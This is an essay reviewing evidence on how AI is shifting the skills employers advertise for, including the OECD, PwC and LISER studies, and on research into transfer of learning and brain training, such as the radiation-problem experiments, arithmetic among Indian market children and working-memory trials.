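AI jobs were nearly twice as likely as other jobs to require skills such as resilience, agility or analytical thinking. A doubling of AI hiring in an industry was associated with a 5 percent increase in demand for complementary skills outside AI jobs. Demand for substitutable skills fell modestly, and the positive effects were up to 1.7 times as large as the negative ones.

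Mäkelä and Stephany count an ad as demanding complementary skills if it lists just one of them. They chose this low threshold to lose as few ads as possible, but it makes ads with more skills more likely to qualify. If each skill in an ad had a 5 percent chance of being on the complementary list, an ad with five skills would have a 23 percent chance of qualifying and an ad with twenty would have a 64 percent chance, even if both employers cared equally about resilience. So if ads for AI jobs tend to list more skills, part of the measured difference comes from the length of the lists.

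They report that employers offer 5 to 10 percent more pay to data scientists who also have resilience or ethics skills. In AI jobs, premiums for complementary skills grew over the period, while customer service, summarising and text review became less popular and less valuable.

The external effects are hard to attribute to AI. Industries that hire many AI specialists may also be growing faster, employing more graduates or moving more work online, and any of these could lead employers to ask for teamwork or digital literacy. A correlation across industries can't separate those causes from AI, however many ads it covers. The study is good evidence that employers often mention AI and human skills together, but much weaker evidence that AI made those skills more valuable.

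### Exposed occupations and exposed workplaces

Green wrote his study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. He used job ads from ten of them and excluded jobs requiring AI skills, so his results concern people who may use AI at work but don't build it. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the share of ads listing at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill rose by 8 percentage points by 2021–22, starting from 2012–13 in the English-speaking countries and 2018–19 in the others.

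This finding may support the usual advice less strongly than it seems to. Demand for these skills also rose in less exposed occupations, according to the OECD's *How is AI changing the way workers perform their jobs*, a policy brief based on the study. General digitalisation could explain much of the increase, and pay for social skills had been rising for decades before generative AI.

Green therefore also compared workplaces in the same industry and region whose staff differed in their exposure to AI. In the more exposed workplaces, the share of ads listing management, business, digital or cognitive skills fell by over 3 percentage points relative to the less exposed ones. The average workplace posted about 20 ads, so the OECD equates this to roughly one fewer ad per workplace listing such skills. The share listing emotional and communication skills had a smaller relative decline.

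The two findings are compatible, because the second compares workplaces. If the share of ads listing a skill rose by 10 points in typical workplaces and by 7 in exposed ones (again invented figures), demand would have grown in both, but exposure would have reduced the increase by 3 points. Someone who reads only the first finding would conclude that AI complements these skills, but the better comparison suggests mild substitution.

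The policy brief uses an insurance company to illustrate how this could happen. Sales agents used to check randomly selected customer files for problems, which took analytical and financial skill, and then contact the customers. An AI tool now lists the accounts most likely to cause trouble, so the agents do less analysis and talk to customers more. A companion paper, Green's *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in Canada* (2024), reports results consistent with this. In Canadian workplaces more exposed to AI, demand for social and language skills rose while demand for business, management and digital skills fell. Overall, the OECD results are somewhat more encouraging for skills in dealing with people than for general cognitive skills.

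The job ads also reflect an earlier kind of AI. The exposure measure matches AI progress between 2010 and 2015 to the abilities each occupation requires, and doesn't record whether a workplace used AI. An updated measure that includes generative AI gives almost the same ranking of occupations. But the ads predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they can't show how employers responded to it.

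*How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, covers 75 million job ads posted in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg from 2018 to 2023. LISER concludes that AI changed the mix of skills in ads but not the number of ads. It reports rising demand for AI, data and prediction skills, and argues that workers need critical judgement and managerial reasoning alongside them.

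### PwC's barometer and a framework for schools

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) draws on more than a billion job ads and is far more optimistic. PwC has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI. Its report adapts Autor and Thompson's distinction between jobs that lose their easier tasks and jobs that lose their harder ones. PwC calls the first group "professionalised" (22 percent of advertised jobs) and the second "democratised" (52 percent). Advertised salaries rose by 37 percent in professionalised jobs between 2021 and 2025 and by 26 percent in democratised ones. PwC describes this gap of 11 percentage points as 42 percent faster growth.

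Since 2018, the number of skills employers demand has risen by 68 percent in professionalised jobs, but also by 33 percent in democratised jobs, which are supposed to need less expertise than before. Some of the growth probably reflects changes in how employers write ads.

PwC also reports that entry-level jobs highly exposed to AI increasingly require skills once expected of senior staff, such as team building and mentorship. US postings for these "seniorised" roles grew by 35 percent between 2019 and 2025, while postings for other exposed entry-level roles fell by 10 percent. But some of this difference could result from how PwC identifies new skills. It counts a skill as new to an occupation if entry-level ads mention it no more than five times in 2019 and more than ten times in 2025. If 1 percent of an occupation's entry-level ads mention mentorship in both years, and the number of ads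 grows from 400 to 1,200, the mentions rise from 4 to 12 and mentorship counts as new. Growing occupations are therefore more likely to qualify as seniorised. PwC also cautions, about a related chart of entry-level postings, that AI may not have caused the pattern.

The barometer's most quotable wage figure, an average premium of 62 percent, is for AI skills rather than human skills. It appears in PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), the press release for the report.

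The Burning Glass Institute, a US labour-market research organisation that supplied Mäkelä and Stephany's data, has tried to use this kind of evidence to advise schools. In *Which Skills Matter Now?*, Andreason, Sigelman and colleagues (2026) analyse AI's effect on 1,000 work skills and relate those skills to 140 high-school learning objectives, which they sort into ones to deepen, transform, streamline or anchor. No school subject loses relevance in their framework, and they argue that pupils need a deeper conceptual understanding of skills exposed to automation so that they can direct and evaluate AI. The framework is more useful to a teacher than a list of virtues because it distinguishes between parts of a subject. But matching a classroom objective to a work skill doesn't establish that pupils who meet the objective will have the skill at work.

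### Is AI weakest at the skills employers want most?

Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, claim to have found a "capability-demand inversion", in which language models do worst at the skills that matter most in jobs exposed to AI. If that were right, it would be a strong reason to teach those skills. They gave four models 263 written tasks covering the 35 skills in the US government's occupational database. The models averaged 73 out of 100 for mathematics and 72 for programming, but only 46 for reading comprehension and 42 for active listening.

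A program scored the answers on length, structure and words that suggest reasoning, without checking whether they were right. It gave extra credit for calculations in mathematics tasks and for working code in programming tasks, the two skills that scored highest. The models also scored higher on hard tasks than on easy ones, which Jadhav and Danve attribute to longer answers on the hard tasks. A short, correct answer to a reading question could easily get a low score.

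The inversion is a weak correlation of −0.20 across the 35 skills, and a correlation at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). The models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large, also weren't current. The paper, dated April 2026, lists GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 as candidates for future testing, but all three were already available. AI may still be relatively weak at listening to a distressed client or judging an ambiguous situation, but this test provides almost no evidence of it.

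### Why a wage premium is not the return to teaching

Even a reliable premium would not show how much more pupils would earn if a school taught them the skill. If data science ads that mention resilience really do offer 5 percent more, making pupils more resilient might raise their earnings by much less than 5 percent, or occasionally by more.

Jobs whose ads mention a skill may pay more for other reasons. For example, a sample might have equal numbers of junior ads at $100,000 and senior ads at $140,000, with resilience mentioned in 20 percent of the junior ads and 30 percent of the senior ones. Ads that mention resilience would then offer $124,000 on average and the others about $118,700, a premium of 4.5 percent, even though the word makes no difference to pay at either level. A researcher who knows each job's seniority can correct for it, but correcting for a demanding manager, a richer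 firm or anything else the ad leaves out is harder. Selection causes a similar problem in data on people, because workers who list leadership on their profiles might have earned more even without it.

Employers can't observe persistence directly, so they may also pay more for a signal of it, such as having finished a gruelling course. If the course only reveals who was already persistent, graduates earn more without having become more productive. If schools made the course easy enough for everyone to pass, employers could no longer use it to tell applicants apart.

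The value of a skill can also depend on a worker's other skills. A firm might pay 5 percent more for resilience in someone who can build a statistical model, but nothing extra for it in someone who can't. An average premium among data scientists therefore measures what resilience is worth in people who already have data science skills. A school that cut mathematics lessons to make room for resilience training could lower its pupils' pay even if the training worked and the premium was real.

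Fashions in job advertisements make these premiums harder to track. Employers copy old ads and competitors' ads, and a recruiter can easily add "curious" or "adaptable" to a template. If such a word spreads from a few well-paid technology firms to everyone else, its measured premium will shrink even if the work hasn't changed. A skill that every employer needs but none mentions has no measurable premium. Literacy is close to this case, yet teaching someone to read would be worth far more than a 5 percent wage premium.

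Researchers could, in principle, measure how much teaching a skill raises pay. They could offer a course to randomly chosen applicants, check whether it improved the skill, and compare their pay years later with that of applicants who were not offered the course. Job advertisements cannot replace that experiment, because they show which skills employers want but not how applicants acquired them.

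## What transfer of learning is and when it fails

For centuries, schools defended teaching Latin and geometry partly by arguing that these subjects train the mind. Few pupils would ever need to translate Cicero or prove a theorem, but teachers believed that the effort strengthened memory, reasoning and attention, much as exercise strengthens a muscle, and that pupils could then use these abilities on anything. Educators called this the doctrine of formal discipline. Modern advice to teach critical thinking or adaptability relies on a similar idea, but aims to train the general ability directly instead of through a subject like Latin.

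The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the doctrine in 1901. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of paper rectangles until they were much more accurate, then estimated larger areas and other shapes. In others, they practised judging weights, or searching a page for words containing certain letters, and then did the same with new material. If practice strengthened a general power of judgement or observation, all the gain should have carried over. Usually only part of it did, and sometimes hardly any, even though the tasks looked almost alike.

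Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that learning carries over from one task to another to the extent that the two share elements. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, illustrate the theory with calculus. Analytic geometry should help a student learn calculus because the two subjects overlap, but there is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure should. Shared elements can be concepts as well as things a person sees on the page.

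The theory has survived for more than a century, but it is vague about what an element is. Researchers can nearly always explain transfer between two tasks by pointing to something the tasks share, or explain its absence by saying the tasks share too little. To predict transfer, they have to describe how far apart two tasks are before they test anyone.

### How far is far?

Near transfer is common enough that people rarely notice it. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, give the examples of someone who knows Samsung phones using an iPhone, and someone who can cook spaghetti Bolognese making chicken pasta. Providers of general-skills courses promise far transfer, which is transfer between fields that share little. Most cases fall between the two, and a case can be near in one respect and far in another.

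Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the lack of progress in a century of debate about far transfer on researchers comparing studies that differed in several ways at once. Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions for classifying such studies. Three describe the content of the transfer: the skill learned, the change in performance researchers look for, and the demands on memory. The other six describe how the context of learning differs from the context of use. The table applies all nine to three cases.

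| Dimension | Algebra to physics | Chess to mathematics | A school curiosity lesson to a job change twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A procedure, such as solving for an unknown | Knowledge of positions, perhaps a habit of planning ahead | A tendency to ask questions |
| Change in performance | More correct answers | More correct answers | Exploring a new field and learning it faster |
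| Memory demands | Carry out a method that the equation suggests | Recognise that an idea from chess applies | Remember, recognise and act without a prompt |
| Knowledge domain | Close | Distant | Unknown when the lesson takes place |
| Physical context | Same school | Same school or a club | Classroom to workplace |
| Time | Days to months | Weeks to months | Twenty years |
| Function | Schoolwork to schoolwork | Game to schoolwork | Schoolwork to earning a living |
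| Social setting | Mostly alone | With an opponent, then alone | With classmates, then with colleagues and employers |
| Form | Written symbols | Board and pieces, then written symbols | Class discussion, then documents, meetings and practical work |

Algebra is close to physics on almost every row. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, list algebra among the subjects in which teaching abstract rules along with examples has led students to use the rules elsewhere without prompting.

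Chess and school mathematics differ greatly in content, even though they are taught close together in place and time. Sala and Gobet explain that strong chess players rely on knowing tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, which have no counterpart in fractions or geometry. Trials provide little evidence that chess lessons improve mathematics skills.

The curiosity lesson is far from its goal on every row of the table. Even a convincing trial showing that chess improves mathematics within a school term would be weak evidence that the lesson would achieve its goal. Barnett and Ceci considered it misguided to estimate one average effect for all far transfer, and the table suggests why, since the average would combine cases as different as those in the last two columns.

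Advocates of teaching curiosity could reply that curiosity is a trait. If a lesson made a child permanently more curious, she would be more curious in every later job without having to remember the lesson or recognise that it applied. That would remove most of the difficulty in the last column, but only if lessons can change the trait and the change lasts.

### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments on transfer use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must use rays to destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour without harming the healthy tissue they pass through. Strong rays would destroy both, and weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

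Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a whole army would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once.

Only 8 percent of students who received no story found the converging-rays solution. Among students who read the story and knew they should try to use it, 76 percent found at least part of the solution. So people can apply a solution from warfare to medicine, two subjects about as far apart as chess and mathematics.

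Outside a laboratory, though, nobody tells people which memory will be useful. In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak presented the story as part of a memory test. Students memorised three stories, with the general's in the middle, and after a short break tried to solve the radiation problem. Gick and Holyoak told only some of them that one of the stories might contain a hint. They also ran a version with only the general's story, in which students tried the problem before getting the hint.

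| What students received | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story, with instructions to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Three memorised stories and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| One memorised story, before a hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students, including those who needed the hint | 17 | 76% |

Students without the hint remembered the general's story as well as those with it, but 12 of the 15 said that using the stories had never occurred to them. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one had really seen the connection. Memorising the story raised the success rate from 8 percent to 92 percent when students had a hint, but only to 20 percent when they didn't. Without the hint, students therefore got about a seventh of the benefit the story could have given them (12 percentage points instead of 84). The groups were small,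 so the fraction is rough, but the gap between 92 and 20 percent is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

People can therefore know something and fail to notice that it applies. Psychologists call such knowledge "inert". Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) explain in *Reviving Inert Knowledge* that one situation usually reminds people of another because the two are similar on the surface, with similar characters or settings. A tumour, for example, reminds people of other illnesses before it reminds them of a siege. Experts are better than novices at recalling relevant knowledge, probably because they organise what they know about their own field by its underlying structure.

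School tests tend to hide the problem. Pupils taking a quiz at the end of a unit on spotting weak arguments know to look for weak arguments, so the quiz measures what they can do with a hint. An employee who reads a confident sales forecast gets no such hint, so much less of the classroom gain may carry over to work than the quiz suggests. A colleague or an AI system could supply the hint, which would make it less important to notice when an idea applies and more important to be able to apply it.

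People can also transfer the wrong idea. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students first had to suggest their own ways of capturing the fortress. Of those who proposed sending small groups one after another along a single road, 42 percent went on to propose spreading the radiation over time, compared with 14 percent of the rest. That doesn't solve the problem, because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour. Even the helpful story had a drawback, since students who read it came up with fewer alternative solutions.

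### Arithmetic in the market and at school

People in a laboratory study may meet a puzzle about tumours only once, but children practise arithmetic for years. Shopkeepers and teachers would both say they use the same arithmetic. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 Delhi schoolchildren with no experience of selling.

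In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities from 201 working children. A researcher might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay the 37-rupee total with a 200-rupee note. By their second try, between 95 and 98 percent of the children got each sale right, most of them without paper. The researchers then explained who they were and gave the same children a standard school test. Only 54 percent could do two-digit subtraction, and 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Nearly all had attended school long enough to cover subtraction, and most had reached the year when schools teach division.

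The Delhi studies added the comparison with school children, who "sold" goods to a researcher in a pretend market.

| Task | Market children | School children |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real or pretend; school children had paper and unlimited time | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Five hypothetical sales, paper allowed | 61–96% | 94–98% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Sales in a later study; school children had a time limit and no paper | 85% | 10% |
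| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a boy buying vegetables, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

In hypothetical sales, the market children made more mistakes as the questions became less like their usual work. When the question involved the goods they sold at the usual price, 96 percent answered correctly. That share fell to 88 percent with a new price, 69 percent with a second item, and 61 percent with an unfamiliar way of pricing. The children also used pen and paper more often, with 4 percent doing so for their own goods, 41 percent for two items with unfamiliar pricing, and 58 percent for sums with no context. Banerjee and colleagues think that when the problems were unfamiliar, the children turned to school procedures they had never properly learned.

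At their stalls, many of the children broke sums into easier pieces. To multiply 43 by 11, they took ten 43s and added one more. The school method of multiplication depends on the same property of numbers, but its steps look different, and the children didn't connect the two. School children had the opposite weakness. Many turned 24 × 8 into a long addition of eight 24s, and some went on to count with tally marks. Banerjee told MIT News that they had "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it" (*Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work*).

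This is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-elements theory, because the sums at the stall and in the classroom are mathematically almost the same. The theory fits better if the elements are the steps a learner carries out, since the two groups of children used different steps.

Nervousness and lack of effort don't seem to explain the results. Starting with market problems lowered the working children's stress but didn't improve their subtraction. Small rewards made no clear difference to either group.

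The failure of school arithmetic in the market is harder to interpret. Schoolchildren did very well on hypothetical sales when they had paper and plenty of time, so they evidently understood what a sale required. The most striking figure, 1 percent, comes from a multi-step problem that they had to solve in their heads, although they normally relied on paper. They failed partly because they lacked speed and practice in mental arithmetic.

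The researchers also gave children spoken problems with identical numbers, either as bare sums or set in a concrete situation. Market children got 72 percent of the concrete problems right and 64 percent of the bare sums. School children did slightly worse on the concrete problems, with 73 percent right compared with 78 percent of the bare sums. These differences are much smaller than the gaps in the table, so most of those gaps must come from the different methods the children had learned and the conditions in which they had to use them.

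The two groups also differed in their families and schooling, so the study can't isolate the effect of working in a market. It does show that a person can practice a skill successfully for thousands of hours and still be unable to do closely related work in another setting. If that happens with arithmetic, where the two kinds of work clearly overlap, a school has little reason to assume that teamwork learned in a class project will carry over to a hospital ward.

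### Preparation for future learning

Some researchers think such tests measure the wrong thing. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, a chapter from a Stanford research group, notes that scholars have described transfer both as very hard to find and as everywhere if you know where to look. It describes school superintendents who wanted pupils to leave school able to "learn for themselves", which is a different goal from solving a new problem at first sight.

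Most transfer experiments isolate people from books, colleagues, feedback and second attempts, although almost nobody works that way. In 1999, John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz proposed that researchers instead ask whether earlier learning helps people learn the next thing faster, which they called preparation for future learning. A nurse who moves into hospital management may know nothing about budgets on her first day and still understand them sooner because of what she learned before.

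On this view, the radiation experiments are more encouraging. Students who had memorised the stories seemed to have learned almost nothing useful until the experimenter gave them a one-sentence hint, after which nearly all of them could solve the problem. A test without the hint would have missed most of what they had learned.

An experiment can support the theory only if it includes something new to learn. Researchers would randomly assign people to two kinds of teaching, then give half of each group a short lesson on an unfamiliar topic before a final test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 percent of the people in each group who don't get the lesson solve the final problem. Among those who do get it, 60 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second solve the problem. The lesson was then 25 percentage points more effective after the first kind of teaching than after the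 second. An ordinary transfer test, which doesn't include the lesson, would have found no difference.

Schwartz and Lee Martin published an experiment of this kind with ninth-grade statistics pupils in 2004. Some pupils first tried to invent their own way of comparing scores from different distributions, while others learned and practised a method the teacher showed them. The first group gained more from a worked example that the researchers included in the later test. This is evidence for preparation for future learning, but the new material was in the same subject and came soon after the first lessons.

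Banerjee and colleagues gave some market children a hint to imagine an abstract sum as a sale, and some school children a hint to round the numbers and split the problem up. Neither hint made a detectable difference. The students with the radiation problem had a complete solution in memory and only needed to notice it. The Indian children apparently lacked something that a hint couldn't supply, although a few weeks of good teaching might have.

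The most encouraging recent result from schools comes from a 30-school American trial of a programme that taught reading through science and social studies. Fourteen months after the programme ended, children who had received it for three years did better on state mathematics tests than children who had received it for one. Gilbert and Kim (2026), who analysed the trial in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, estimate that better reading accounts for about half of the gain.

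They describe this as far transfer, but the mathematics tests consisted mostly of word problems, so reading was one of the shared elements. Better readers may have understood the questions more easily, learned more from a year of mathematics lessons, or both. Either way, reading prepares children for later learning because so much of it involves text. It's less clear that a course in curiosity or adaptability would help as directly with other subjects.

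Preparation for future learning is hard to test over the twenty years that matter for careers. Researchers would need a long-running randomised trial that measured how much instruction each person needed to become competent in unfamiliar work. Without such evidence, a supporter of any course could explain away every failed transfer test by saying the benefit will show up later.

### Teaching that makes transfer more likely

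The Lookstein Center's *Teaching Transfer* says schools act as if transfer will happen by itself. It calls this the "Bo Peep" theory, after the nursery rhyme in which lost sheep come home if left alone. Laboratory studies suggest several ways teachers can encourage transfer.

- Give more than one example, and vary the setting. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried stating the principle behind a single story. Needham and Begg (1991) report that this rarely led people to use it on the radiation problem without prompting, whereas reading two different stories did.
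- Have learners compare the examples. Catrambone and Holyoak gave students the general's story and one about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw water on a blaze at the same moment. Of those who wrote down how the stories were alike, 47 percent solved the radiation problem without a hint, against 16 percent of those who only summarised each story.
- Direct the comparison towards structure. Left to themselves, many students noted that both stories had a hero who saved the day. More specific questions about the goal, the obstacle and the method brought out the idea of small forces converging.
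- State the principle as well as showing it. Abstract rules work best together with examples, as in the algebra teaching mentioned earlier.

The benefit of comparison alone was easily lost. When Catrambone and Holyoak had students fill in an unrelated questionnaire for half an hour before the radiation problem, only 11 percent of those who had compared the stories solved it without a hint, about the same as people who had never read them. With a hint, the figure rose to 71 percent. Waiting a week reduced unprompted success only slightly, so Catrambone and Holyoak concluded that the change of context did more harm than the delay. This is discouraging for schools, because moving from school to work changes the context much more than a questionnaire does.

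They eventually overcame it by combining several kinds of help. Students studied three stories or problems, answered detailed questions about what these had in common, and a week later met a version of the radiation problem that mentioned the rays arriving "all at once". Seventy-four percent solved it without a hint. The experiment had only 23 participants, and the researchers had chosen the examples and adjusted the wording with the final problem in mind. Teachers can choose examples in a similar way when preparing pupils for surgery or accountancy, but for jobs that nobody can yet describe, they have to guess which problem structures will recur.

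People can still benefit from comparing cases in adulthood. Gentner and colleagues studied how 124 management consultants, with about 15 years of experience on average, learned to use a type of contract whose terms depend on a future event. Half compared two written cases, and half studied the same cases separately. In a practice negotiation afterwards, 59 percent of the pairs who had compared cases used such a contract, against 33 percent of the others. When the researchers asked the consultants for an example from their own past, 35 of the 64 who had compared cases gave one that fully fitted the principle, against 21 of the 60 who hadn't. The comparison had helped them recall relevant experience, in some cases from years before.

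## Whether training or schooling raises general mental ability

Students in the radiation experiments often had the solution in memory but failed to notice that it applied. Raising general mental ability would avoid that difficulty, because people who could reason better and keep more in mind would do so in any field. It would be the most direct way to achieve far transfer, if anyone could do it. General mental ability also predicts performance at school and at work, so even a small permanent rise could help people in many jobs, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

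IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15, so a gain of 0.2 SD is 3 IQ points. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from the knowledge and vocabulary a person has built up. In a common test of fluid intelligence, Raven's matrices, people see a grid of patterns with one piece missing and choose the piece that completes it. School knowledge helps very little on this test, so researchers often use it to check whether training has improved reasoning itself.

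### The hope for working-memory training

Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something with it, such as adding 48 and 37 without paper. People with more of it tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence and at school. Some psychologists inferred that working memory limits how well people reason, and that exercises to enlarge it would improve reasoning in general.

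In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported an experiment that seemed to confirm this. Their trainees practised the n-back task, which shows a series of items and requires a response whenever the current item matches the one n steps earlier. In a 2-back game with letters, the sequence K, T, K calls for a response at the second K. The trainees improved on a matrices test they had not practised. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, note that such a result would challenge much of psychology if it held up, because earlier research had found that intelligence was very hard to raise and that learning was mostly confined to the field in which it took place. Companies including Cogmed and Lumosity sell brain-training exercises, in an industry worth billions of dollars.

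Supporters of chess and music lessons make a similar argument. They say that chess takes concentration and working memory, so playing it should strengthen both. Chess players outscore non-players on tests of cognitive ability by about half a standard deviation, according to a meta-analysis that Sala and Gobet summarise, and students at music conservatories have outscored novices on Raven's matrices. But these gaps may exist because clever children are more likely to take up chess or music and stick with it.

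### What the trials add up to

Sala and colleagues combined the trials in a second-order meta-analysis, which averaged the results of 14 other meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. The table shows their far-transfer results, in standard deviations, from tests of skills such as reasoning, processing speed, language and mathematics. The last column includes only studies with active control groups and corrects for publication bias.

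| Training | All studies, uncorrected | Active controls, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 |
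| Music lessons, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess lessons, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Games combined with physical exercise, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The average effect was 0.12 SD, or just under 2 IQ points, before any correction. Either excluding the studies without active controls or correcting for publication bias lowered it to 0.04 SD, and doing both lowered it to zero. The choice of control group also mattered in Sala and Gobet's earlier analysis, which found that music lessons raised children's scores by 0.25 SD compared with passive control groups, but by only 0.03 SD compared with children who did some other activity.

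People did get better at tasks like the ones they had practised. With active controls and the correction for publication bias, working-memory training raised scores on memory tasks by 0.14 SD in adults and 0.49 SD in typically developing children. Sala and colleagues doubt that the trainees' working memory had grown. If it had, they argue, reasoning and schoolwork should have improved too. They think the trainees had probably just learned how to handle a certain kind of test.

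Some of the zeros in the table have stronger evidence behind them than others. For example, only three chess studies had an active control group. Sala and colleagues corrected for publication bias in several ways, and when the main method found no clear benefit, they generally chose the estimate closest to zero. This made the last column look more uniform, but it can't have changed the overall result much, because the average with active controls was already only 0.04 SD. A more serious limitation is that the analysis covers only tests taken immediately after training, because too few trials tested people again later.

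Small samples help explain why so many early results looked promising. The typical trial had about 20 people in each group. A trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is around 0.9 SD, or more than 13 IQ points from a few weeks of exercises. For the same chance of detecting a more believable effect of 0.3 SD, researchers would need about 175 people per group, and almost no trial has had that many.

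With 20 people per group, a difference must reach roughly 0.64 SD to be statistically significant. If training raised scores by 0.3 SD, only about 15 percent of such trials would find a significant benefit, and all of those would report an effect at least twice the true size. If training did nothing, about one trial in forty would still find a significant benefit by chance, and publication bias makes that trial more likely to appear in the literature.

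### Could the average hide a programme that works?

In 2019, the psychologist C. Shawn Green and 47 other researchers published recommendations for better trials of cognitive training and called for more funding. According to Gobet and Sala, Green's group rejected "brain training" as a category because every programme differs from the others in some way and will have its own pattern of effects. The group also thought that the trials' methods differed too much to compare easily. If the group is right, a zero average across many programmes is weak evidence about any particular one.

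Gobet and Sala answer that researchers can measure whether programmes differ in their effects. Trial results vary by chance even when every programme has the same effect, especially if the trials are small. Meta-analysts can estimate how much variation remains after allowing for chance. Sala and colleagues found almost no remaining variation for far transfer.

Gobet and Sala use an example from a statistics textbook to show how chance variation can mislead. A computer simulated 30 studies of whether satisfied employees are more committed to their employer, each with about 40 people and all based on a single true correlation of 0.33. The correlations it produced ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. It also assigned the organisations' characteristics at random, yet 83 percent of the studies in large organisations found a significant link, against 50 percent of those in small ones. A reader who did not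 know the data were simulated could easily build a theory on that difference.

They apply similar reasoning to the idea that training helps only some people. If the average effect is zero and some trainees gained, others must have lost, and nobody has a good explanation of how a memory game would lower someone's mental ability.

These arguments are strong, but they don't rule out the possibility that a few programmes work. If one programme in ten raised reasoning by 0.3 SD and the other nine did nothing, the average would be 0.03 SD, the same figure Sala and colleagues got when they pooled all the trials with active controls without correcting for publication bias. One effective programme would make results vary somewhat more between trials than chance alone would, but small trials measure such variation imprecisely. A school offered a brain-training product should therefore assume that the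 product doesn't improve reasoning until a large trial of it shows otherwise.

Later meta-analyses have mostly agreed with the 2019 one. Gobet and Sala cite several from 2019 to 2021 in which working-memory training, music and exercise games had far-transfer effects close to zero compared with active controls. They and their colleagues carried out most of these, but Kassai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about training children's executive functions, the abilities that control attention and impulses.

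The main disagreement is over control groups. In 2020, Au and colleagues found that trials with active and passive control groups produced similar results, which would make participants' expectations a poor explanation for the early gains. Gobet and Sala object that Au and colleagues included meta-analyses with overlapping studies and mixed far transfer with near transfer, where expectations make little difference. The two sides also define an active control differently. One laboratory in Padua has repeatedly reported medium to large benefits from a memory exercise for older adults, but its control groups often only filled in biographical questionnaires. When other researchers compared the same exercise with a demanding visual-search task, they found no far transfer.

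### Memory lessons in German classrooms

A large trial in Mainz, Germany, had a very different result. In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) studied 572 first-graders aged six and seven. They randomly assigned 15 classes to working-memory training and 16 to a control group, with classes from both groups in the same schools.

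For 25 consecutive school days, children in the training classes spent about half an hour of one morning lesson on Cogmed's memory games, which got harder as the children improved. Eight of the ten games involved remembering visual or spatial information. The teacher introduced the games like any other new topic, and the children didn't know they were in an experiment. The control classes had their normal lessons at that time, mostly mathematics and German, so the comparison already accounts for any learning the training classes missed.

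All the children took computer tests before the training and three times afterwards. The trained children were soon 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations ahead on a visual working-memory task that differed from the games, and stayed ahead for a year. Most of the other gains appeared only later.

| Test | 4–5 weeks after training | 6 months | 12–13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.17 SD, not significant | 0.24 SD | 0.38 SD |
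| Raven's matrices | No significant gain | 0.24 SD | 0.24 SD |
| Holding back an automatic response | No significant gain | No significant gain | 0.33 SD |
| Reading | No significant gain | No significant gain | 0.23 SD |
| Arithmetic | No significant gain | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Sustained attention | No significant gain | No significant gain | No significant gain |

Three years after the training, Berger and colleagues asked parents which kind of secondary school their child was about to enter. The trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to be going to a Gymnasium, the academic track that leads to university. That is half the gap in the control group between children whose mothers had a degree (86 percent) and children whose mothers didn't (54 percent). This is a large effect for about 12 hours of games, and the choice of track strongly influences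 later education and wages.

Berger and colleagues were surprised by the size of the effects and suggest several reasons for them. Most earlier trials stopped testing within a few months, whereas these gains took six months or more to appear. A child with a slightly better working memory may learn a little more from each lesson, which may help her with the next one. This resembles the idea of preparation for future learning. Training whole classes may have helped too, because children in Mainz usually keep the same classmates and teacher for four years, and a class that behaves better is easier to teach.

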